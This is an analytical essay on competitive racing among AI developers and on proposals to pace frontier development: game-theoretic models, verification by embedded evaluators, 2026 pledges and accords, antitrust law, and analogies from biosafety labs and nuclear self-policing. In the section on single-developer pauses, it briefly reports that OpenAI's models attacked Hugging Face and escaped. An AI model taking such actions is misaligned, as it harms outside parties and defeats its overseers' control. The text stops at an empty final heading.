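Rivals can judge whether a developer is racing without knowing how its model works. Several kinds of facts would help them do this without exposing weights or code, though each discloses some information.

| Fact | What rivals would learn | What it might give away |
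|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power spent on research | whether a developer is speeding up or slowing down | how much capacity it has left for customers |
| Start and end dates of large training runs | whether it has paused | its release plans |
| Results of safety tests | whether its systems misbehave, and how often | weaknesses that attackers could use |
| Reports of incidents | mistakes that they may be making too | flaws that it has not yet repaired |
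| Test scores of unreleased models | how far ahead it is | that a new ability is possible |

The first two look safest because they reveal little about methods. Scores for unreleased models are the riskiest, even if the developer doesn't explain how it got them, because rivals can learn from them that a new ability is within reach and that the race is close.

Developers would also have to prove that the information they shared was true. An outside evaluator could work inside a developer, see the confidential records and report only the conclusions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) mentions embedded evaluators as a way to track internal research, because a developer that secretly broke an agreement could build a lasting lead before anyone noticed. The evaluator would be a new route for leaks, especially if the same organisation worked for several developers, and spies would have good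 reason to recruit its staff.

An evaluator would also find it hard to report only facts that make developers less inclined to race. It might announce when the leader was far ahead, which gives those behind less reason to take risks, and say nothing when rivals were close. But developers would soon learn to infer from its silence that the race was close.

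## Why agreements between developers are hard to make and keep

Even if developers could verify one another's promises, each would keep a promise to slow down only if breaking it paid less.

### The cartel condition

Economists know this problem best from price cartels, in which rival firms agree to charge high prices. In the textbook version, N equal firms share a profit of M each period, so each gets M/N. A firm that slightly undercuts the agreed price takes the whole market and earns M for one period. The others then start a price war that eliminates every firm's profit from then on.

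Let δ be the weight that a firm gives to next period's profit, so that at a δ of 0.9 a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. A firm that keeps to the agreement expects

M/N × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M/(N(1 − δ))

while a cheat gets M once. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

The weight must be at least 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Each extra firm reduces each firm's share of the cooperative profit, but the reward for cheating remains M.

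A period here is the time that rivals need to notice cheating and react. If firms discount the future at 10% a year and notice cheating within a month, the weight δ is about 0.992, and as many as 126 firms could sustain a cartel. The limit falls to 11 firms if they take a year to notice, and to five if they take two years. δ also falls if the market may not last. If cheating takes a year to notice and there is a 20% chance each year that one firm wins the market permanently, δ is about 0.73 and no more than three firms can cooperate. A developer is in a similar position if it expects the first company to automate AI research to gain a permanent lead.

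A developer that breaks a pacing agreement endangers itself as well as the others, which gives it a reason for restraint that a firm lacks when it cheats on a price cartel to take money from its partners. But retaliation does more harm among developers. A price war at least benefits customers, while developers that respond to cheating by racing increase the danger to everyone. A developer that has moved ahead in secret may also keep its lead, whereas a price cutter loses its advantage once the others match its price.

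### Racing and pacing under a shared danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that face a shared risk of disaster. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety work can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means staying level with the threshold by advancing at speed g.

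At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profit grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress makes it shrink at a smaller rate β. In the simplest version, the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Both are therefore better off pacing if

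λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

A second cutoff determines what a leader does if its rival will race in any case. By slowing to speed g, the leader gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth and avoids the hazard for a while. It gains from doing so only if

λ > (1 − g)α

Suppose that safety advances at half of full speed, α is 20% a year and β is 10%. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year, which gives three regions:

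- Below 5%, the firms prefer racing even after allowing for the disaster, so no agreement to pace can last.
- Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are stable. Both firms would rather pace, but a leader will slow down only if it expects its rival to slow down too once it has caught up.
- Above 10%, a leader gains by slowing down for a time even against a rival that never will, so a rule of racing in every situation is no longer stable.

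The gap between success and failure can be small in the middle region. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that difference is enough to make it race.

When firms pace in this model, the leader waits while the laggard races until it draws level. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, waiting would take too long, so the leader keeps racing. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before safety work has fallen far behind. Faster safety research also makes restraint more attractive. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall from 5% and 10% to 1% and 2%.

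The firms count only their own lost profits, so racing would be the only stable outcome even with a 4% yearly chance of a disaster that killed millions of people. Pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to others.

#### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a rival sees a new model only after a delay, L, when its developer deploys it. A firm that races in secret can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. The rival may then race as well, but it can't close the gap.

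The table applies their equations to the figures above, with a discount rate of 30% a year.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| below 5% a year | none |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | any delay |

With these invented inputs, a delay of about seven months, as long as GPT-4's, would prevent pacing at a hazard of 5.5% but not at 6%. Revealing internal progress is therefore most necessary when developers think the danger is moderate.

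The model has only two firms, so it doesn't show how much harder pacing would be with ten. The cartel condition suggests it would be harder, and each extra developer might also advance in secret.

### Conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make a developer more likely to cooperate:

- **High trust:** it is confident that the others will cooperate.
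- **Shared upside:** it gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- **Low exposure:** it loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- **Low advantage:** it gains little by defecting while the others cooperate.
- **Shared downside:** it loses a lot if everyone defects.

Developers have a shared reason to cooperate because a disaster could harm all of them. But hidden capabilities make it hard for them to trust each other, and when a lead lasts, a developer has a lot to gain by breaking an agreement and a lot to lose if a rival breaks it. Having more developers probably damages trust the most, because each has to be confident that every rival that could overtake it will comply.

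### Promises and pauses up to December 2026

Developers and governments have made several promises that bear on these conditions.

| Promise | Who made it | What it covers | Who checks | What a defector gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing, 2025 | members of the Frontier Model Forum | flaws, threats and worrying capabilities | the members themselves | others' warnings without giving its own |
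| Pause pledge, removed in February 2026 | Anthropic | pausing if safeguards fall short | Anthropic | time against its rivals |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | 1,386 employees of AI companies | a request to the US government | nobody | nothing, since it binds no company |
| Pauses, August and November | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | parts of training and some releases | mostly the company itself | an earlier model |
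| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | access similar to an employee's | the evaluators, as far as their access goes | secrecy about its progress |
| White House Accord, September | five developers and Nvidia | safety controls and audits | an outside auditor and a board committee | the cost of the controls |
| Incident channel and dialogue, September | the United States and China | reporting incidents and further talks | no known inspector | silence about its own failures |

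#### Sharing information and promising to pause

Developers give up little by sharing safety information. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, agreed to exchange information about risks. A developer that warns others of a new attack loses almost nothing and may get a useful warning in return. It has less reason to report its embarrassing mistakes, even though rivals can learn from them, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's in July 2026.

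Promises to pause are much harder to keep. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That condition is reasonable for a single developer, but if several closely matched developers all adopted it, none would pause, because none would have a significant lead. This is most likely when many developers are at the frontier.

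The employees who signed the July letter described the same difficulty from inside the companies, citing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace development. The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry see a coordination problem, but employees can't commit their companies to a solution.

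#### Pauses by single developers

According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and held up work on its next model, Astra, after its models attacked Hugging Face. Axios reported that the training pause lasted two weeks.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The delay, from November to January, will last at least six weeks and gives the company time to improve the model's security and alignment. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no particular incident caused the training delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January.

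These decisions suggest that developers will sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI had a strong reason of its own to find out why its models had escaped, but Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by immediate self-interest. The delay is also a fairly large sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead.

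There is little sign that rivals slowed down in response. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had endorsed pacing in September. Google was hardly exploiting Anthropic's delay, since Amodei had not yet announced it, but the releases show that endorsing pacing commits a company to little. Gan's model implies that restraint by one developer achieves only a fraction of what a common rule would.

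#### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer, with access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step.

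Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would also let evaluators in. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", without committing xAI to anything specific. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* says that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. The two largest rivals thus agreed to admit evaluators, who could check whether a promise was kept, but did not settle what they would promise about speed.

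Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, a first step towards a pacing agreement, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers are not giving them the full access they promised. He thinks this is because even well-meaning developers have intellectual property to protect. If he is right, evaluators may be able to confirm that a company follows its safety procedures but not to rule out hidden advances, which they would need to do for a pacing agreement to work.

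It is also unclear what evaluators should measure. Amodei's model was the SALT arms-control talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, while a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. A workable pacing agreement would probably also have to focus on things others can check, such as when a large training run starts, even if they are poor measures of progress.

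For example, when one of its new models advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on later models, except for safety work. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check this without measuring the speed of the research. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei would like the law to require a wait of possibly 60 to 90 days.

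#### The White House Accord

On 29 September leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signatories include all five developers in Epoch AI's figures on computing capacity, so this promise covers more of the leading American developers than the other promises do. No Chinese developers signed it.

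The accord's content is more modest. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team verify that the controls work, and add an external auditor and an independent board committee. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, which is hostile to the accord, counts 308 words in it and finds no deadlines and no consequences for a company that ignores it. AI Central also argues that the signatories already had the arrangements they promised. If so, compliance is likely, but the accord may have changed little.

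The accord does not limit speed, so a developer can race without breaking it, and the reward for racing could be large. In the main example in Gan's model, a developer that gets a year ahead of two equal rivals raises its chance of winning the commercial prize from 33% to 55%. The signatories' plan to meet regularly and set safety standards may be more useful, because they could add to those standards later.

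#### The United States and China

After a summit in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, and a dialogue whose next exchange was due by November. Neither country is known to have promised to slow its AI development.

The US and Chinese governments had both publicly rejected Amodei's call or its premises. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The state newspaper China Daily compared the proposed agreement to a club that writes its rules before saying who may join. Amodei had given China grounds for suspicion, because he wants the United States to slow down while using export controls to stay ahead.

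The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models two such rivals. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. That outcome ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. On this reasoning, the incident channel could matter more than it appears to, if the reports convince each government that the danger is real. But a government that believes the winner takes everything has much to gain by defecting, whatever the reports contain.

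### Competition law

American companies that agree among themselves to slow AI development risk violating antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output, one of the most serious violations.

Whether an agreement is legal depends largely on which of two tests the court applies. Agreements between competitors that only fix prices or limit production are illegal in themselves, even if the companies had a good purpose. If a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court applies the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to slow down together would therefore be much riskier than a joint safety research programme in which each company sets its own timetable.

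Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that companies can't justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers would have to make a similar argument about racing.

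As written, European law is no more lenient. The European Union's treaty specifically prohibits agreements between companies that limit technical development, although it allows exemptions for those that bring wider benefits. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. So competition law can also protect safety, by preventing developers from agreeing to limit their safety efforts.

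A developer that pauses or lets in outside evaluators on its own doesn't violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because it has made no agreement with competitors. The law therefore leaves developers free to take the steps that put them at the greatest disadvantage if rivals don't follow, but discourages the joint commitment that would reassure them that rivals will.

#### The lawsuit over the September replies

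In September 2026, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this reduces the value of paid subscriptions. According to *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026), the complaint treats the public replies to Amodei's essay on 12 September as a large part of the agreement and traces its start to the July letter.

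Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs accept the need for a slowdown but object to companies arranging it privately. Their case looks difficult on the facts reported so far, because the replies set no speed, date or penalty, and a court usually needs more than public statements of similar opinions to find an agreement. But the suit could still discourage developers from making more precise commitments, which would be more useful for safety but also better evidence for the plaintiffs.

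#### Ways to make an agreement legal

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research and standard-setting some antitrust protection. Courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance usually pay only actual damages if they lose, instead of three times as much. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for pacing and recommends involving the government or seeking a new exemption from Congress.

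Amodei also thinks that some forms of coordination will need government mediation or a waiver. Altman replied that developers needn't wait for an exemption to begin. They may both be right, because Altman was writing about giving the public confidence in safety, which evaluators and standards can help with, while Amodei was also considering limits on progress.

A waiver may be hard to get. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law, has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to keep competitors out, according to AI Central.

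Gan argues for distinguishing limits on research from agreements on prices or output. At a given level of capability, a pacing rule moves computing power from research to customers, who might get more use of existing models but wait longer for better ones. But Gan's model has no prices, so it can't show that customers would be better off, and Gan does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

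### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Many critics share Ferguson's suspicion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford the regulations Amodei wants, which would "strangle new companies in the cradle". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The economist George Stigler argued more generally, half a century ago, that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit.

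The American Conservative also questions whether the evaluators are independent. It reports that the evaluation group METR gets part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Such ties don't show that an evaluation is wrong, but rivals and the public would have reason to doubt a report from an evaluator that Anthropic had chosen and paid.

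Amodei's proposals don't fit the charge completely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that companies compete for staff partly on safety, so one developer's good practice can spread without any agreement. He also wants a federal law to let states pass stricter ones, and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. He also accepts that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Mowshowitz agrees with him on state law and liability. He doubts that audits and risk reports will have any force, which is a different complaint from the one that they will crush new companies.

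Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that limiting the rules to frontier developers doesn't solve the problem, because the companies that can afford the lawyers will write the rules and then keep others out. This is a fair objection to rules that a newcomer must satisfy before reaching the frontier, but a weaker one to rules that apply only to developers already there, because their rivals don't have to comply until they catch up.

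How a rule affects incumbents depends largely on how it slows development. If every developer has to slow by the same proportion, the leaders keep their lead for longer. If only a model that advances the frontier has to wait, as under Anthropic's 14-day rule, followers gain ground during the wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, the leader holds back while its rival catches up. The second kind of rule protects incumbents less, but it would bring more developers level at the frontier, which would make an agreement harder to keep.

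## Laboratories and reactors: accidents, lone actors and self-policing

Biologists and reactor operators faced versions of these problems long before AI developers did. Hundreds of organisations work with dangerous germs, and a germ that escaped from any of them could in principle spread around the world. Dozens of companies run nuclear reactors, and an accident at one company's reactor can turn the public against all of them.

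### Accidents in high-containment laboratories

Laboratory precautions fall into four biosafety levels. At the highest, level 4 (BSL-4), staff wear sealed suits to work with viruses such as Ebola. Precautions are somewhat lighter at level 3 (BSL-3), and most research on dangerous influenza viruses takes place in reinforced BSL-3 laboratories.

The number of BSL-4 laboratories rose from 25 to 69 in about a decade, according to The Japan Times (2023), citing a tracking project at King's College London and George Mason University. The real growth was probably smaller, because 18 of the 69 were still planned or under construction (Dark Daily's *Of 27 BSL-4 labs assessed, Global Biolabs ranked only seven*) and *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives a count of 38 for 2010 and 2011. On those figures, the number in operation grew by about a third.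 Eleven of the 18 new laboratories are in Asia, where many of the countries building them score poorly on managing biological risks, according to King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023).

The United States alone had 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in 2008, but nobody has a complete list for the world, according to CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*.

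The best public record of accidents comes from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates American work with dangerous germs and toxins such as anthrax and ricin. Laboratories must report to the program every theft, loss and release. A release can be as minor as a needle prick or a spill outside a safety cabinet.

| Year | Registered organisations | Reports of losses | Reports of releases |
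|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 291 | 12 | 233 |
| 2018 | 253 | 8 | 193 |
| 2023 | 226 | 8 | 215 |
| 2024 | 230 | 9 | 273 |

The loss and release counts for 2015 come from Metro US's *First ever biosafety report details 199 mishaps with toxic agents*. The campaign group Judicial Watch quotes official figures of 13 losses and 219 releases for 2019. Releases fell to 170 in 2022, then rose again.

The incidents were less serious than these numbers suggest. Eight of the nine losses in 2024 were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth. One worker fell ill after a release in 2023, and nobody did in 2024. No release in either year led to an infection that spread to anyone else.

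Between 2015 and 2024, the number of registered organisations fell by a fifth while reports of releases rose by 17%. In 2024, places outside the register sent in 190 of the 273 reports, typically after a hospital or clinic had found a dangerous germ in a patient's sample. The germs they find most often, such as *Brucella*, rarely pass from person to person, so the yearly totals are a poor measure of pandemic risk.

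More serious escapes have happened. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists a smallpox outbreak linked to the University of Birmingham in the 1970s and three SARS outbreaks that began in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. None became a pandemic. Some researchers suspect that a laboratory or vaccine trial caused the 1977 influenza pandemic, and the origin of Covid-19 is still disputed.

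### The risk of a pandemic from one laboratory

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reported that they had altered the H5N1 avian influenza virus so that it could spread between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Critics feared that an altered virus might spread that way if it escaped.

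Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger in four steps:

1. Regulated American BSL-3 laboratories had reported four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year). That is a yearly chance of about 0.2% for each laboratory.
2. If a worker caught a virus that spread easily between people, the chance of worldwide spread was between 5% and 60%, judging by earlier studies.
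3. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.01% and 0.12% that a laboratory starts a pandemic in any one year.
4. A pandemic might infect a quarter of humanity or more and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. On average, each laboratory-year would then cost between 2,000 and 1.4 million lives.

A different set of records gives a higher rate of infection. Laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had three known infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work, which is about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year. A laboratory with five such workers would have a nearly 5% chance of an infection each year, more than 20 times the figure in the first step.

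#### Fouchier's rebuttal

In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) replied that figures from ordinary laboratories did not apply to his own. His staff work in pairs when handling animals, keep every experiment inside closed cabinets, wear masks and have been vaccinated against H5N1.

After allowing for such precautions, Fouchier put the chance of infection at 1 in 10 million a year for each worker, or 1 in a million for the ten people with access to his laboratory combined. He also thought an infected worker would almost certainly not infect anyone else.

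| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infection of a worker, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| Spread after an infection | 5% to 60% | at most 0.003% |
| Both, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.12% | once in 33 billion years or less |

The results differ by a factor of 3 million to 40 million. The real gap is wider, because Fouchier's final figure is for infecting one other person, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's is for a pandemic.

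In *Reply to "Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) accepted that American laboratories had reported no accidental viral infections between 2004 and 2010. But a clean record over a limited period does not prove that the risk is tiny. When an event has not happened in n trials, statisticians usually take 3/n as the upper limit of its plausible rate. For about 2,000 laboratory-years, that limit is 0.15% per laboratory-year, hardly less than the 0.2% Lipsitch and Inglesby had started from. They added that workers had caught viruses and other germs in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories often fail to report infections.

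Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, argued that the danger would be serious even if Fouchier were right about infections. For illustration, Klotz assumed a 10% chance of worldwide spread and 140 million deaths. With Fouchier's estimate of one infection in a million years, this gives an average of 14 deaths per laboratory-year. If Fouchier is also right about onward spread, the average falls to about 0.004. Fouchier replied that Klotz had given no scientific reason for choosing a different adjustment for the precautions.

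That is a fair complaint, because nobody has measured how much each precaution helps. But Fouchier's own figure has the same problem. A rate of one in a million years is too low to check against any existing record, and counting a separate reduction for each precaution assumes that they don't fail together. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps to regulate this work, exposed some of its staff to possibly live anthrax and sent out an influenza sample contaminated with H5N1. Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research*, notes that critics took such mistakes as evidence against the safety procedures on which Fouchier relied.

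The American government commissioned an independent assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the assessment put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in all such American research at between 0.002% and 0.1%. This range is wide, but it is far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's. Two of Gryphon's researchers, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later called for basic research into how laboratory accidents happen, in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*.

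#### How the total grows with the number of laboratories

Fourteen laboratories were altering avian influenza viruses in 2017 so that they could spread through the air between mammals. The table gives the chance of at least one disaster in ten years for different numbers of laboratories, assuming the laboratories are equally careful and fail independently. For Fouchier's figures, a disaster means that an infected worker infects someone else.

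| Laboratories | Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1 in 3.3 billion |
| 14 | 1.4% | 15% | 1 in 240 million |
| 50 | 4.9% | 45% | 1 in 67 million |

The number of laboratories matters a great deal if Lipsitch and Inglesby are right, but hardly at all if Fouchier is. Lipsitch and Galvani had already warned in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) that even a moderate-sized programme would be dangerous. If ten laboratories worked for ten years, each with a 0.2% chance of an infection per year, the chance of at least one infection would be 18%.

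Fouchier's figure also applies to a single, unusually careful laboratory. If 13 laboratories were equally careful and the fourteenth took only ordinary precautions, nearly all of the risk would come from the fourteenth. Klotz concluded that the world should pause this research until only "a few special BSL4+ labs" carry it out.

AI developers have even less data than biologists. They have no long record of laboratory-years, and past accidents are a weaker guide because a new model can do things its predecessors could not. Biologists with decades of records can still produce estimates that differ by a factor of millions, so there is little reason to trust any single figure for p, the chance that a developer builds a misaligned system.

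### Two scientists who went ahead

In an accident nobody chooses the outcome. In two cases from 2018, scientists deliberately did what many of their colleagues thought they should not.

#### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He said he wanted to make them resistant to HIV. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 had said it would be irresponsible to bring about such births before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines also prohibited them. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and some had advised him against them, but none warned the public.

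The case partly fits the unilateralist's curse. Many laboratories had the necessary skills and nearly all held back, so the most optimistic one decided for all of them. But the curse is a theory about honest mistakes, whereas He Jiankui stood to gain fame and perhaps money, and a Chinese court found that he had forged ethics documents. The direct risk also fell on a few children rather than on the whole world.

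The court sent him to prison for three years in December 2019. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, had announced similar plans that year, but no birth is known to have followed. Punishment after the event may have discouraged imitators. It would be much less useful against a misaligned AI system or an escaped virus, because the first case could be disastrous.

#### Horsepox

David Evans and a small team at the University of Alberta made the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA and published their work in January 2018. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. The drug company Tonix paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Many biosecurity experts objected that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox, and that safer vaccines already existed.

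Evans had told a World Health Organization committee about the virus in late 2016, when it already existed. By the time most critics heard of the project, they could only oppose publication. Two journals rejected the paper, though perhaps not only because of the danger. A third accepted it after its review committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

This publication fits the curse better than He's experiment does. The work was legal, and the people involved seem to have sincerely disagreed about its value. An author needs only one willing journal, and nobody can withdraw knowledge once it is published.

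It is still uncertain whether publication was a mistake. No harm has come to light, and if the vaccine research proves valuable enough, Evans and the third journal were right to publish.

### Two research pauses

Biologists have also paused research together, at least for a time. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In January 2012, after the controversy over the altered influenza viruses, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a pause in that kind of work.

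| | Recombinant DNA | Influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists who signed | 11 | 39 |
| Planned length | until an international conference | 60 days |
| Actual length | about 7 months | about 12 months |
| What ended it | agreement on precautions matched to the risk | a declaration by the researchers that it had served its purpose |

(*COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* says only that the influenza pause lasted more than eight months. The researchers formally ended it in January 2013.)

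About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium on recombinant-DNA experiments with rules. Most experiments could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier work, but the most dangerous had to wait. The American government turned these recommendations into guidelines the following year.

The influenza pause ended with less agreement. The researchers said they had explained the benefits of their work and that governments had had time to review their policies, but the dispute over the safety of the work continued. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding similar research on influenza, SARS and MERS, and it did not resume funding until December 2017.

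No breach of either pause became public. One reason may be that scientists usually have to publish to get credit, and publishing a forbidden experiment would expose them. An AI developer, however, can profit from a secret advance by using it inside the company, without ever explaining when or how it made the advance.

Influenza researchers also depended on a common funder, which the leading AI developers lack. Both of the disputed H5N1 studies received money under an American government grant, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Because the funder could stop several teams at once, restraint was easier to enforce, at least among the researchers it paid.

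Neither pause restrained people who worked in secret. In the 1970s the Soviet Union was expanding a hidden biological weapons programme that included genetic engineering, and a promise among Western academics did nothing to stop it. The influenza pause had more signatories than the 1974 letter and lasted longer, which suggests that a temporary pause can work with a few dozen parties. But two cases are too few to separate the effect of the number of parties from the effects of publicity, money and what the researchers were giving up.

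### How American reactor operators policed themselves

Reactor operators built a more lasting arrangement. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but frightened the public and damaged every company with a nuclear plant. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, says that companies cancelled about 100 planned plants afterwards and that the industry went 32 years without a new licence. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand also played a large part.

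The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. A panel appointed by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), but no law required it. The National Academies note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, was considering stricter rules. The companies therefore had a reason to act before the agency did.

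#### Inspections, peer pressure and insurance

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to every American nuclear plant about once every two years. The team includes experienced operators from other companies, who spend much of the visit watching people work and then report what the plant should improve. INPO also gives each plant a grade, which it keeps from the public but reveals to the heads of all the companies at a yearly meeting. There, the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses could be ruined by that plant's mistakes.

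Insurance adds to the pressure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners share the cost if an accident does more damage than the responsible company's own insurance covers. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks the companies created INPO because the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 made them realise they were insuring one another. That can only be part of the explanation, because the law at the time capped each owner's share at $5 million per reactor. The loss of public trust probably worried them more. Congress raised the cap to $63 million in 1988.

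Owners also need insurance for the plants themselves, which Devanney says is nearly impossible to get without belonging to INPO. The companies' joint insurer considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a poor inspection could raise a company's premiums even if nothing went wrong.

At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, peer pressure helped to remove the managers, but only after a regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a severe assessment of their own conduct, and the two top executives soon left.

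#### What followed

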